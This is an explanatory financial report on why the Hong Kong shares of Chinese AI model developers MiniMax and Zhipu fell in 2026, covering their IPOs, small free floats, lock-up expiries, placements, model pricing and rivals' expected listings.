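# Expected 2027 Listings of Chinese AI Model Developers and the Pressure on MiniMax and Zhipu Shares

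## MiniMax, Zhipu and how a competitor's listing can affect a share price

MiniMax and Zhipu are Chinese developers of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by 22 October their shares had each fallen more than 80% from their highs, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026). Rivals were also preparing to list. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI of Beijing was aiming for the first quarter of 2027. How much did the expected listings contribute to the fall in MiniMax and Zhipu shares?

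### The two companies

Zhipu began in Beijing in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, where its co-founder Tang Jie is a computer scientist. Its models are called GLM. The company listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology and has since been renamed Z.AI Co., Ltd.; abroad it mostly goes by Z.ai. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports that 534.0 million yuan, or 73.7% of revenue, came from installing models on customers' own servers. The rest came from the cloud, where customers send requests to Zhipu's machines through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a fragment of text. Zhipu says its customers included nine of China's ten largest internet companies and 242,000 developers who paid for a coding subscription.

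That mix reversed within six months. Z.AI Co., Ltd. (2026) reported half-year revenue of 953.9 million yuan in *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, more than in all of 2025. The API and the open platform for developers generated 86.5% of it. Cloud sales grow faster than installations, but their gross margin in 2025 was much lower, at 18.9% against 48.8%.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, was established in December 2021, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai*. Its founder, Yan Junjie, is chairman and chief executive. Its early products were aimed more at consumers than Zhipu's were, and included Hailuo AI, which generates video, and Talkie, an app for conversations with AI characters. MiniMax (2026) said it had served more than 236 million users by the end of 2025 and that over 70% of that year's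 revenue came from abroad. It too has moved toward selling access to its models. According to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, developers and enterprises brought in 63.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 30.3% a year earlier.

MiniMax's and Zhipu's accounts for 2025, the last year before they listed, show two small, fast-growing businesses with losses several times their sales. *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* (Lin, 2026) gives the terms on which each company then sold its shares.

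| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 724.3 million yuan (about $105 million) | $79.0 million |
| Growth on 2024 | 131.9% | 158.9% |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 25.4% |
| Adjusted net loss | 3.18 billion yuan (about $460 million) | $250.9 million |
| Net loss | 4.72 billion yuan (about $680 million) | $1.87 billion |
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Shares sold and price | 37.4 million at HK$116.2 | 29.2 million at HK$165 |
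| Sum raised | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |

MiniMax's net loss is far larger than its adjusted loss because of an accounting rule. Before the listing, investors held preferred shares that they could convert or redeem, and the company had to record these as a liability at their current value. As MiniMax's valuation rose, the liability grew, and the company recorded the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. This loss was nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to Yicai Global. The preferred shares converted into ordinary shares at the listing, which removed the liability.

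The adjusted losses are the better guide to how much money each company needs, and they are still large. Zhipu's was almost exactly equal to its research and development spending, which was 4.4 times its revenue. MiniMax spent about 2.5 times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, much of it on rented computing for training. It held $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at that half-year's rate, and said it had met its cash needs mainly by raising finance.

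MiniMax and Zhipu cannot pay for their models out of established businesses, as Alibaba and ByteDance can, Osawa pointed out in *Two IPO-Bound AI Model Developers Reveal Their Losses* when the two companies filed to list. Chinese venture capital is also thinner than Silicon Valley's, and many global investors keep away for fear of Chinese and American regulators, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026). Neither founder promises profits soon. In July, *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reported a letter in which Tang put two years of research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as the sum of all human intelligence, ahead of short-term income. Yan had just pledged to take no salary until MiniMax reached AGI. Companies with such plans will have to keep selling shares or borrowing, so a fall in the share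 price hurts them directly, because at half the price they must issue twice as many shares to raise the same sum.

### How a Hong Kong listing works

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares then trade on an exchange. To list in Hong Kong, a company hires banks as sponsors and applies to the stock exchange, which examines the application alongside the city's securities regulator. Mainland businesses must also file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission. An applicant may keep its papers confidential at this stage, so investors often learn of a planned IPO from the press months before they can read the company's own documents. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, for example, relays a report from the Chinese outlet LatePost. Once the exchange is satisfied, the company publishes a prospectus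 with audited accounts, takes orders from institutions and the public, and sets a price. Trading starts a few days later. The company receives the money from new shares sold in the IPO, but none from later trades between investors.

To make sure of enough orders, the banks usually sign up cornerstone investors, who receive a fixed allotment in return for agreeing not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up. Founders and earlier backers also have lock-ups, often longer ones. The shares that can be traded at a given time are the free float, which can be tiny. Jiang's figures for Zhipu in mid-July, a price of HK$1,645 and a market value of HK$730 billion, imply about 444 million shares, of which the IPO had covered some 8%. Sun (2026) put the shares due to leave lock-up in July at 5.76% of the total, and those due in January 2027 at as much as 40%. Caixin Global (2026) linked the July date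 to the cornerstone investors. If all the July shares belonged to them, only about 12 million shares, less than 3% of the company, were free to trade in the first six months.

With so few shares on offer, a modest amount of buying or selling moves the price a long way. This is not apparent from market value, which is the latest trading price multiplied by all existing shares, including the great majority that nobody could have sold that day. When a lock-up ends, holders are free to sell but do not have to, and other investors may sell beforehand because they expect those holders to sell.

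A listed company that needs more money can arrange a placement, a sale of new shares to selected investors, usually below the market price. If a company with 100 shares trading at HK$10 places ten more at HK$9, the business plus the new cash is worth HK$1,090, or about HK$9.91 for each of the 110 shares. Existing shareholders lose little from the discount in this example, but investors may also take a placement as a sign that more will follow.

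Mainland listings and Stock Connect both widen the pool of money available to buy AI developers' shares. In late April 2026, Zhipu began preparing for a second listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. MiniMax took the same first step toward a mainland IPO a month later, as China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* reported. Stock Connect lets mainland investors buy eligible Hong Kong shares through their own brokers; Chinese reports call these purchases southbound money. A newly listed share does not qualify automatically, so mainland investors may have to wait longer than others to buy it.

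### How an expected listing can move the price of a share that already trades

Investors pay a scarcity premium when they want to own a certain kind of business and few such companies are listed. According to 吕 (2026), in *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, MiniMax and Zhipu would have earned this premium because Hong Kong had no other shares focused purely on large models, so investors who wanted exposure to the industry crowded into the two.

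A fund manager might think a share is worth HK$100 on the company's prospects but pay HK$150 because clients want a Chinese model developer and there are almost no others to buy. If several more will list within a year, the manager can wait for them, and so can the investors the manager hoped to sell to. This HK$50 premium starts to shrink as soon as people believe in the new listings, long before any newcomer trades and even if the company's sales don't change. Nobody can observe the premium directly. It is the share price minus an estimate of what the company's prospects are worth, and such estimates can differ widely for a business that loses several times its revenue while that revenue multiplies.

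Funds also need cash to buy a new share. Many keep little on hand and limit how much of their assets they hold in any one industry, so a manager who wants Moonshot may sell some Zhipu or MiniMax to make room. How much they sell depends on the size of the new listing. Kitson's report said Moonshot hoped to raise as much as $5 billion, compared with roughly $1.2 billion for the two January IPOs together. Most of this selling should come close to the IPO, when buyers have to pay, although some holders will sell earlier to get ahead of the rest. The effect on prices may also be temporary, because other investors can buy cheaply when a share has fallen only because funds needed cash.

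The newcomer's accounts and share price also give investors a comparison for valuing the older shares. Until it publishes a prospectus, a private company can choose which figures to disclose. A common choice is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which scales a recent month's subscription and usage revenue up to a year. ARR is unaudited, and it overstates yearly revenue if that month was unusually good. The prospectus adds audited sales, margins and losses, and the IPO adds a price. If Zhipu traded at 100 times its yearly revenue and a rival with faster growth and smaller losses sold its shares at 40 times, Zhipu's shareholders would have to justify the higher multiple or sell. Valuations from private funding rounds allow a rough comparison earlier, but most of the information comes only with the prospectus.

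The same comparison can work in the older companies' favour. If the rival in that example had sold its shares at 150 times revenue and they had risen on the first day, Zhipu would have looked cheap. A larger group of listed developers also attracts analysts and specialist funds that would not follow just two companies. While the rival is still private, investors who cannot buy it may buy MiniMax or Zhipu as a stand-in. Lin was similarly hopeful in April, when there were already reports of listings by Moonshot and another developer, StepFun, suggesting that the newcomers might enter a market where investors had already shown they were willing to value such businesses. The effect of an expected listing on its peers' shares therefore has to be established from evidence, and it can change from one month to the next.

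### Product competition

A competitor can push down a company's share price without being listed itself. If it releases a better or cheaper model, the company may lose customers or have to cut prices to keep them. Investors then expect less revenue, and the share falls because the business is worth less. IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported that MiniMax and Zhipu shares both dropped sharply in late October after Moonshot, which had not listed, presented a new model. Alibaba's models also compete with Zhipu's GLM, but Alibaba listed years ago, so this competition doesn't give investors a new share to switch to.

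If Moonshot ruled out an IPO for good, the scarcity premium would remain, funds would not have to make room for its shares, and no prospectus would appear. But Zhipu would still lose developers who found Moonshot's model better value. Both listed companies had become more exposed to such losses by mid-2026, because most of their revenue now came from a kind of access that developers can often switch to another supplier with little work. Yan has argued that the danger is smaller than it looks because AI is not a zero-sum market. Each year's new demand far exceeded what existed before, Yan said on a call about the 2025 results, which the American radio station WIXX covered on its site. That is a reason to expect several developers to grow at once, but it does not protect the prices they can charge.

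The two kinds of pressure sometimes overlap. An IPO gives the rival money to spend on training or lower prices, which can intensify competition. This effect belongs mostly with competition, because a large private funding round would do the same. News is harder to classify, because a successful model brings a rival customers and also makes its IPO more likely and larger. Holders of MiniMax or Zhipu who sell that day may be reacting to both.

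## January to June 2026: the rise of the only two listed developers

### The two IPOs

Zhipu issued its shares at HK$116.20 and began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It was the world's first IPO of a large AI model developer, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the company. Zhou, in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*, reported that the shares opened at HK$120 and briefly slipped below the issue price before recovering. They closed at HK$131.50, 13.2% above the issue price. Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, put the company's market value at HK$57.89 billion.

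MiniMax followed on 9 January at HK$165, the top of its price range. Demand from institutions was so strong that the company planned to stop taking their orders a day early, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026). MiniMax also sold more shares than first planned. The Star's *MiniMax shares double in IPO debut* (2026) reports that the shares rose 109% to HK$345 on their first day.

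Small investors ordered 1,159 times the number of Zhipu shares available to them, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Reported figures for MiniMax vary. Jiemian News' *MiniMax IPO draws 1,209 times subscription in retail offering* used data from the broker Futu Securities, while Caixin's *MiniMax’s Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026) gave its much higher figure on the same day, from roughly 420,000 bidders. The lower figure seems to count only orders placed with borrowed money, which came to HK$253.3 billion, or 1,209 times 5% of the HK$4.19 billion that MiniMax then hoped to raise. Bloomberg's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026) put the figure at a little over 1,830 by the first day of trading, and this is the best one to compare with Zhipu's 1,159.

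Investors who expect to receive only a small part of their order tend to ask for more shares than they want, so these multiples exaggerate demand. They do show that most bidders received few shares or none. Anyone who still wanted MiniMax shares had to buy them in the market on 9 January from the few investors who had shares to sell.

MiniMax had a much better debut than Zhipu, although China Innovation Watch thought Zhipu had the stronger models. It thought investors preferred a consumer business growing abroad to one that installed software for Chinese companies and state bodies. Zhipu was also on the Entity List, a US government list that restricts a company's access to American technology. Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian told Bloomberg that both short-term speculators and long-term institutions were buying MiniMax, and that some money may have been leaving American shares because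 of worries about an AI bubble.

According to China Innovation Watch, both companies had hurried to list before OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude. It expected an IPO by either American company to absorb much of the money available for loss-making AI companies. The idea that a larger newcomer could draw funds away from Zhipu and MiniMax therefore dates from their January listings, when the expected newcomers were American.

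### The climb to the first highs

The table lists the main share prices from the half-year, in Hong Kong dollars. The MiniMax price for 29 May is calculated from the percentage fall that Caixin later reported.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Issue price | 116.20 | 165 |
| Close on first day | 131.50 | 345 |
| March | 748.50 (during trading, 18 March) | 1,330 (high) |
| 29 May | 1,993 (high) | about 841 (close) |
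| 5 June, noon | 1,300 | 575 |
| 12 June, close | 1,097 | 396 |
| 22 June | 2,980 (high), 2,410 (close) | |

After a quiet start, Zhipu rose more than 20% on each of the next two trading days, according to TMTPost's *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*. New models then pushed both shares up in February, when Chinese developers were competing for users ahead of the New Year holiday. MiniMax released M2.5, an upgrade of its main model, and its shares rose 25% in a half-day session on 16 February. Ke Yan of DZT Research said the model came very close to Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, on some software engineering tests. By then both shares had risen at least 300% since listing, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026).

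MiniMax shares reached an all-time high of HK$1,330 in March, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). That was eight times the issue price and valued the company at around HK$400 billion. TMTPost reported that investors at the start of the year saw more room for growth in MiniMax's consumer apps and foreign sales than in Zhipu's work for domestic organisations, and thought MiniMax's business was more mature.

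Over the spring that preference reversed as interest shifted to agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task, such as writing software, with little supervision. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and businesses will pay for them. Anthropic's sales to businesses were growing very fast, and investors began to treat Zhipu, which had moved early into coding and agents, as its Chinese counterpart. In March Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the company had raised API prices by 83% in the first quarter while usage had grown 400%. Zhipu's shares reached HK$1,993 on 29 May. Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026) attributed the rally to a growing appetite for leading Chinese AI companies, despite a price war at home and doubts about profits.

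### How the small free float magnified the moves

The two companies' values multiplied by eight and seventeen in five months, more than a few good model releases would normally produce, partly because very few shares were for sale. Fourteen cornerstone investors had taken HK$2.72 billion of MiniMax's IPO, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*. At the issue price, that is about 16.5 million of the 29.2 million shares sold. If earlier shareholders could not sell either, fewer than 13 million shares were free to trade, about 4% of the company.

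Google Finance's *MiniMax Group Inc* shows the price falling from HK$532 to HK$486 on 5 February, an ordinary trading day. The fall took about HK$14 billion off a market value of more than HK$150 billion. Average daily volume at the time was 1.77 million shares, worth some HK$860 million at the lower price, so relatively little trading was enough to cause a fall of that size.

Zhipu's float was even smaller. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu Take* (2026) put it at under 3% of the company on the first day, consistent with the estimate above of about 12 million shares. The Hong Kong market-data service etnet recorded intraday gains of about 20% on three days within a month, to HK$674.50 on 24 February, HK$691.50 on 10 March and HK$748.50 on 18 March. The third price was only 11% above the first because the shares lost most of each gain before the next one. Swings this large make it risky to draw conclusions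 from a single day's rise or fall.

Index funds added to demand for the few shares available. These funds hold the shares in a published index, so they must buy shares in any company that joins it, whatever the price. News that Zhipu would qualify set off sharp buying before 8 June, when it and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong. A small float magnifies the effect of selling as much as buying, so it cannot explain whether a share rises or falls.

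### The fall from 29 May to 12 June

The first sharp fall took two weeks. By 12 June Zhipu had closed at HK$1,097, 45% below its 29 May high, and MiniMax at HK$396, 52.9% below its 29 May close, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). Zhipu's loss is measured from its intraday high, so it would be smaller if measured from the close, and the gap between the two companies' losses would be wider. MiniMax was already well below its March high when the fall began, and on 12 June it traded at its lowest since late January, according to 每日经济新闻's *MINIMAX-WP跌超7%，智谱转跌1%* (2026).

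The wider market explains little of this. The Hang Seng Tech Index had lost 8.4% over the previous month, far less than either share lost in half that time. Caixin's headline cited the lock-ups due to end in early July. Both companies had also just announced plans to sell new shares on the STAR Market. Investors were thinking about other large share sales too. Caixin's list of events includes a 4 June note from the broker SPDB International about money moving toward very large listings, and the rocket company SpaceX went public on 12 June itself.

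After both shares plunged on 5 June, TMTPost suggested that the drop might be connected with the loss of their scarcity. New supply would come from the two companies' own mainland shares and the approaching American IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI. If TMTPost was right, this was an early case of expected listings weighing on the two shares, though its argument did not involve Chinese rivals.

MiniMax continued to slide after joining the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June, falling nearly 9% to HK$464.40 the next day, according to Deep News' *MiniMax Plunges 65%*. Traders often buy a stock before it joins an index to sell it to index funds, whose demand drops once they have the shares they need.

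### M3 and its price

MiniMax released M3, its new main model, on 1 June, Hong Kong time. In its announcement, the company said M3 could take in up to a million tokens at once, understand images and video, and operate a desktop computer. It also promised open weights, which would let anyone download the model and run it on their own machines. M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. This was ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's best model at 55.4% but well behind Anthropic's newest, Claude Opus 4.8, at 69.2%, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts, eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

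The list price was $0.60 per million tokens sent to the model and $2.40 per million tokens it produced, with half off for the first week. TMTPost described this as a price rise on MiniMax's earlier models, at a time when Zhipu's increases had gone down well with investors. VentureBeat's comparison of prices shows where it left M3 in the market:

| Price per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
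| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| MiniMax M3, launch week | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| MiniMax M3, list price | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.1 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 |

On 12 June Tencent Cloud, which offers M3 to its own customers, said it would halve its charges for the model from 15 June, according to 智通财经's *Tencent Cloud* (2026). MiniMax also halved the price of M3 that month, and its shares dropped sharply when it did so, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026). The cut made the one-week launch offer the normal price and brought M3 back near DeepSeek's level.

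MiniMax's price cut was worse news for shareholders than a low price from the start would have been, because the company had tried to charge more and given up within weeks. But if MiniMax announced the cut at about the same time as Tencent, it cannot explain most of the fall in the shares, which had already lost 45% between 29 May and 9 June. They fell another 15% in the three trading days to 12 June.

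### Zhipu's second rise

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and through the API on 17 June. According to Dolphin Research, the model briefly ranked third on an index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It also came second in Code Arena's ranking for building websites. Zhipu published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

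In the same week, Anthropic suspended its strongest model, Claude Fable 5, citing American export controls, while Zhipu was giving away a model that ranked not far behind. Dolphin Research expected this to bring Zhipu little extra revenue, since the suspension was temporary and many users still found Claude better in practice, but thought the contrast had made investors willing to pay more for Zhipu's shares.

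Zhipu's share price roughly doubled between 10 and 18 June. On Monday 22 June it rose another 42% in the morning to HK$2,980, then lost most of that gain and closed at HK$2,410, up 15.1%, according to Chang and Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*. With about 446 million shares in existence, the company was worth HK$1.33 trillion at the high and HK$1.07 trillion at the close. Within hours it had gained and lost some HK$250 billion in market value, more than four times its total value after its first day of trading. The roughly 12 million shares that were free to trade were worth only about HK$29 billion at the close.

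News reports that day gave different figures for the shares' gain since January. Chang and Feng's 1,700% is measured from the first day's close. Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) gives a gain of 2,400% at the close, but that figure better fits the morning's high. The shares closed at nearly 21 times their issue price, a gain of about 1,970%.

At its high, Zhipu's market value of HK$1.33 trillion was about 1,620 times its 2025 revenue of about HK$820 million, compared with 62 times at the issue price. Past sales can make a company growing this fast look too expensive, but the valuation was also very high relative to forecast sales. JPMorgan expected revenue to rise by more than 534% in 2026, and even on that figure the high was around 255 times the year's sales.

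JPMorgan's forecasts also help separate the effect of Zhipu's new model from the change in mood. After GLM-5.2 came out, the bank raised its revenue estimates for 2026 to 2030 by 7% to 16% and brought forward its forecast of Zhipu's first annual profit to 2028. It saw Zhipu's decision to drop its API discounts as a sign of pricing power. The share price rose by much more than the revenue estimates, gaining 120% between 12 and 22 June.

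Dolphin Research reached a similar conclusion from ARR. Zhipu would have needed ARR of about $1 billion already, and growth of 30% a month for another six months, to justify a value of about $150 billion at the multiple investors gave Anthropic. Its last published ARR was about $250 million. The firm estimated that Zhipu's usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, had grown by only about 8% a month since March. It calculated that even on hopeful assumptions, Zhipu would end the year at about 80 times ARR, nearly twice Anthropic's multiple.

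MiniMax's shares had no comparable recovery, and their record remained HK$1,330. The company had cut the price of its new model the same month Zhipu effectively raised its own, and its mix of customers was less popular with investors. MiniMax was still growing. In May it reported about 300 million users and said its ARR had doubled in two months.

### What investors believed about the two shares

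In early June, Zhipu and MiniMax were still the only mainstream independent model developers that had listed, and TMTPost wrote that this scarcity had largely driven their valuations. Caixin likewise took Zhipu's record as a sign of enormous appetite for a "pure-play" developer, one with no other business. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet listed either, so investors who wanted such a company could for a time choose between only two shares worldwide.

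Dolphin Research used "scarcity" to mean the small number of companies able to build a model near the frontier, rather than the limited supply of shares. It argued that America had two champions, OpenAI and Anthropic, while China had only Zhipu, so some premium was reasonable. The distinction matters for judging the later fall because a rival can reduce the scarcity of shares by listing, but reduces the scarcity of capable developers by building a better model.

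The prices suggest that investors held both beliefs. In January and February the two shares rose together even though the companies had different products and customers, which is consistent with investors mainly wanting any listed model developer they could get. In June only Zhipu rose to a new high, although MiniMax shares were just as scarce, with a small float and a place in the same index. Being one of only two listed developers may have raised both prices, but it cannot explain why they diverged. Dolphin Research did not expect the shortage of tradable shares to last, because lock-ups would end in the second half of the year.

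## July to September 2026: lock-up expiries and the companies' own new shares

The first lock-ups ended on 8 July for Zhipu and 9 July for MiniMax, six months after their IPOs. Zhipu's shares rose more than 13% that day. MiniMax's shares closed down 17.98% at HK$297.40, according to The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue HK$6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds*. Investors had known both dates for months, but not how many holders would sell.

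### How many shares left lock-up

Published figures for the two expiries seem to disagree because analysts divided the same shares by different totals. MiniMax has Class A shares, which trade in Hong Kong, and Class B shares, which carry extra votes. About 146 million Class A shares left lock-up on 9 July. The investment bank CICC put this at 63% of the Hong Kong shares, according to 刘's *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (2026). Securities Times' *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) gives 46.44% of the whole company's shares. Both are right, because MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* lists 232.5 million Class A shares and 313.6 million shares in all before July's new issue.

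Sun's 5.76% for Zhipu is a share of the whole company, while CICC estimated 11.6%, according to Yicai's *港股“AI双雄”剧烈震荡，解禁期大考在即* (2026). Market values in Guosen Securities' *领先的独立大语言模型公司，产品矩阵快速扩张* (2026) imply that Zhipu had about 446 million shares in total, including about 221 million of the class that trades in Hong Kong. Sun's percentage of the total and CICC's percentage of the Hong Kong class both come to about 25.7 million shares.

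HSBC estimated that only about 5% of MiniMax, or some 16 million shares, had been free to trade before its lock-up expired, so the free float grew about tenfold overnight. Zhipu's free float roughly tripled, from about 12 million shares to 37 million.

### Why MiniMax fell and Zhipu rose

At Zhipu, the lock-up expired only for cornerstone investors. The largest of them had state backing, and institutions with nearly 70% of the cornerstone shares had said they would hold for the long term. At MiniMax, investors who had bought before the IPO could also sell. CICC estimated that financial investors held more than a third of the shares. Such investors usually want to sell eventually and have few business ties to the company that would discourage them.

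MiniMax had tried to reassure the market. Its founders had accepted a 12-month lock-up, and Alibaba and the games company miHoYo, both early shareholders, had promised not to sell. Securities Times reported that more than 80% of the cornerstone and pre-IPO investors said they would keep their shares.

Most holders whose lock-up had expired probably kept their shares, at least on the first day. The five brokers with the largest net sales together sold about 4.1 million more shares than they bought, less than 3% of the number released from lock-up. Morgan Stanley accounted for 2.5 million of these, and several early investors had moved shares into accounts there beforehand. Broker records do not identify the sellers, but Yuan Mei, research director at the Shenzhen technology company Sullivan Jieli, told Securities Times that they were mainly cornerstone and pre-IPO investors. Turnover reached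 HK$6.84 billion, which implies that more than 20 million shares changed hands, compared with fewer than two million on an average day in February.

A shortage of buyers must also have contributed to the HK$20 billion fall in MiniMax's market value, because net selling was fairly modest. Yuan blamed the shortage partly on Stock Connect. Zhipu had joined the scheme on 8 June, so mainland investors could buy the shares its cornerstone investors sold. MiniMax had to wait because companies with unequal voting rights must meet extra conditions, including having been listed for six months and 20 trading days. They also need total turnover of at least HK$6 billion over the qualifying period, which MiniMax exceeded on 9 July alone. Only the waiting time kept it out, and analysts expected it to qualify on 6 August at the earliest.

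On 6 July Citi cut its target price for MiniMax to HK$533, citing the lukewarm reception of M3 and uncertainty about whether the company could keep its users and earn money from them. The new target was still 47% above the share price just before the lock-up ended. Goldman Sachs had been more hopeful three days earlier, noting that MiniMax's managers were confident of reaching $1 billion in ARR by the end of 2026.

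It is impossible to tell from only two companies how much each difference contributed, but the comparison shows that a share price need not fall when a lock-up ends. Huatai Securities had said the expiries could benefit both companies, because a larger free float would increase their weight in the Hang Seng Tech Index and index funds would then have to buy more of their shares.

### MiniMax's placement and convertible bond

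MiniMax announced on 10 July, one day after the lock-up ended, that it would raise HK$16 billion. It sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268, about 10% below the previous close, for HK$9.54 billion. The other HK$6.5 billion came from a convertible bond, a loan the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price instead of being repaid in cash.

The placement increased MiniMax's share count from 313.6 million to 349.2 million, so an investor who owned 1% of the company before it owned about 0.90% afterwards. The new cash made up for most of this dilution. The old shares, valued at the 9 July price, and the new cash were together worth about HK$294 per share after the placement, so the discount cost existing holders only about 1% of the value of their shares.

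The bond dilutes existing shareholders only if its holders convert it into shares. Conversion at HK$335 a share would create another 19.4 million shares and reduce the same investor's stake to about 0.85%. Bondholders have little reason to convert unless the share price is above HK$335. If it stays lower, MiniMax has to repay the bond in 2027 and may need to sell shares or borrow again to do so.

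The bond is zero-coupon, so it pays no regular interest. The Standard, relaying a Bloomberg report on the sales documents, gave a 2.75% coupon and a redemption price of 102.75% of the sum lent. Repayment at that price after a year would alone give lenders a 2.75% return, so the reported coupon may actually be this return.

MiniMax's shares fell 9.68% on 10 July and another 17.13% on 13 July, to HK$222.60. That brought their loss over three trading days to nearly 40%, and left investors in the placement down 17% the day before they received their shares. A discount worth 1% cannot explain losses of this size. Investors may have read the sale as a sign that MiniMax would need more money, or more shares may have been on offer that week than they wanted to buy.

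MiniMax had $1.32 billion at the end of June, so it was not about to run out of cash, but it was spending faster than planned. It had already used 77% of the IPO money set aside for AI infrastructure and model research. It planned to put 80% of the new money into the same areas, including AI chips and fast networks, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026).

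Part of the July fall was temporary. Figures that 吕 gave for 18 August imply that MiniMax closed at about HK$334 on 17 August, 50% above its 13 July close and 8% below its price before the lock-up ended. A rebound like this is expected when a share falls because too many are for sale at once. Mainland buyers may also have helped if MiniMax joined Stock Connect on the earliest possible date.

### Zhipu's two placements

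Zhipu raised much more money while selling a smaller part of the company. At the annual meeting on 22 June, its shareholders gave the directors a general mandate, which lets them issue new shares without another vote. The directors used it on 9 July to place 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588. According to Zhipu's half-year results, the sale raised HK$31.4 billion, about seven times the IPO proceeds, from roughly half as many shares.

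Zhipu's new shares made up about 4.2% of the enlarged company, compared with 10.2% in MiniMax's placement. *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reported that Zhipu's price rose that day. Investors evidently still wanted more Zhipu shares, even as MiniMax's were collapsing.

Two months later, on 13 September, Zhipu announced a second placement, of 21.97 million shares at HK$714, and a zero-coupon convertible bond of about 20.1 billion yuan, hoping to raise about $5 billion in total. The placement price was about 10% below the last close. This time the shares fell almost to the placement price, dropping 9.1% the next day to HK$721, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026).

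In September Zhipu offered 11% more shares than in July for half the money, HK$15.7 billion, because its share price had fallen. By then it had spent all its IPO proceeds and about HK$11 billion, or nearly 35%, of the July money. That HK$11 billion was more than four times its research spending in the first half of the year. The company said its costs had risen faster than expected.

The bond's conversion price is HK$892.50, and full conversion would add about 26 million shares. The table combines these sales with the lock-up expiries, on the assumption that Zhipu completed its September placement on 16 September, as planned, and that buyers in the placements were free to resell.

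| Millions of shares | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Free to trade before July | about 12 | about 16 |
| Left lock-up in July | about 26 | about 146 |
| July placement | 19.8 | 35.6 |
| September placement | 22.0 | none |
| Free to trade afterwards | about 79 | about 197 |
| Extra shares if all bonds convert | about 26 | 19.4 |

The number of shares that investors could trade rose more than sixfold at Zhipu and twelvefold at MiniMax in less than three months, before any Chinese rival had listed. After the September placement, investors could trade about 16% of Zhipu's shares, compared with 56% of MiniMax's. Zhipu therefore had many more shares yet to become tradable, mostly at its larger lock-up expiry in January 2027.

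MiniMax and Zhipu also raised about $11 billion from share and bond sales between July and September, more than twice the $5 billion that Moonshot hoped to raise in its IPO. A fund with a fixed limit on AI shares would have had to make room for these sales before Moonshot's IPO.

### Plans to list in Shanghai

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares on the STAR Market. A company that wants to list on the mainland first signs an agreement with a broker, which checks its accounts and controls and trains its directors in the rules. The securities regulator's local office then reviews this work in an acceptance check. The company can apply to the exchange only after this check, and it also needs the national regulator's approval before it can sell shares.

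Zhipu was further along. It announced on 1 June that its board had approved the plan, and its acceptance check had begun by 17 June, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). It wanted to raise 15 billion yuan, with 12 billion for its main models, 2 billion for its cloud platform and 1 billion for working capital.

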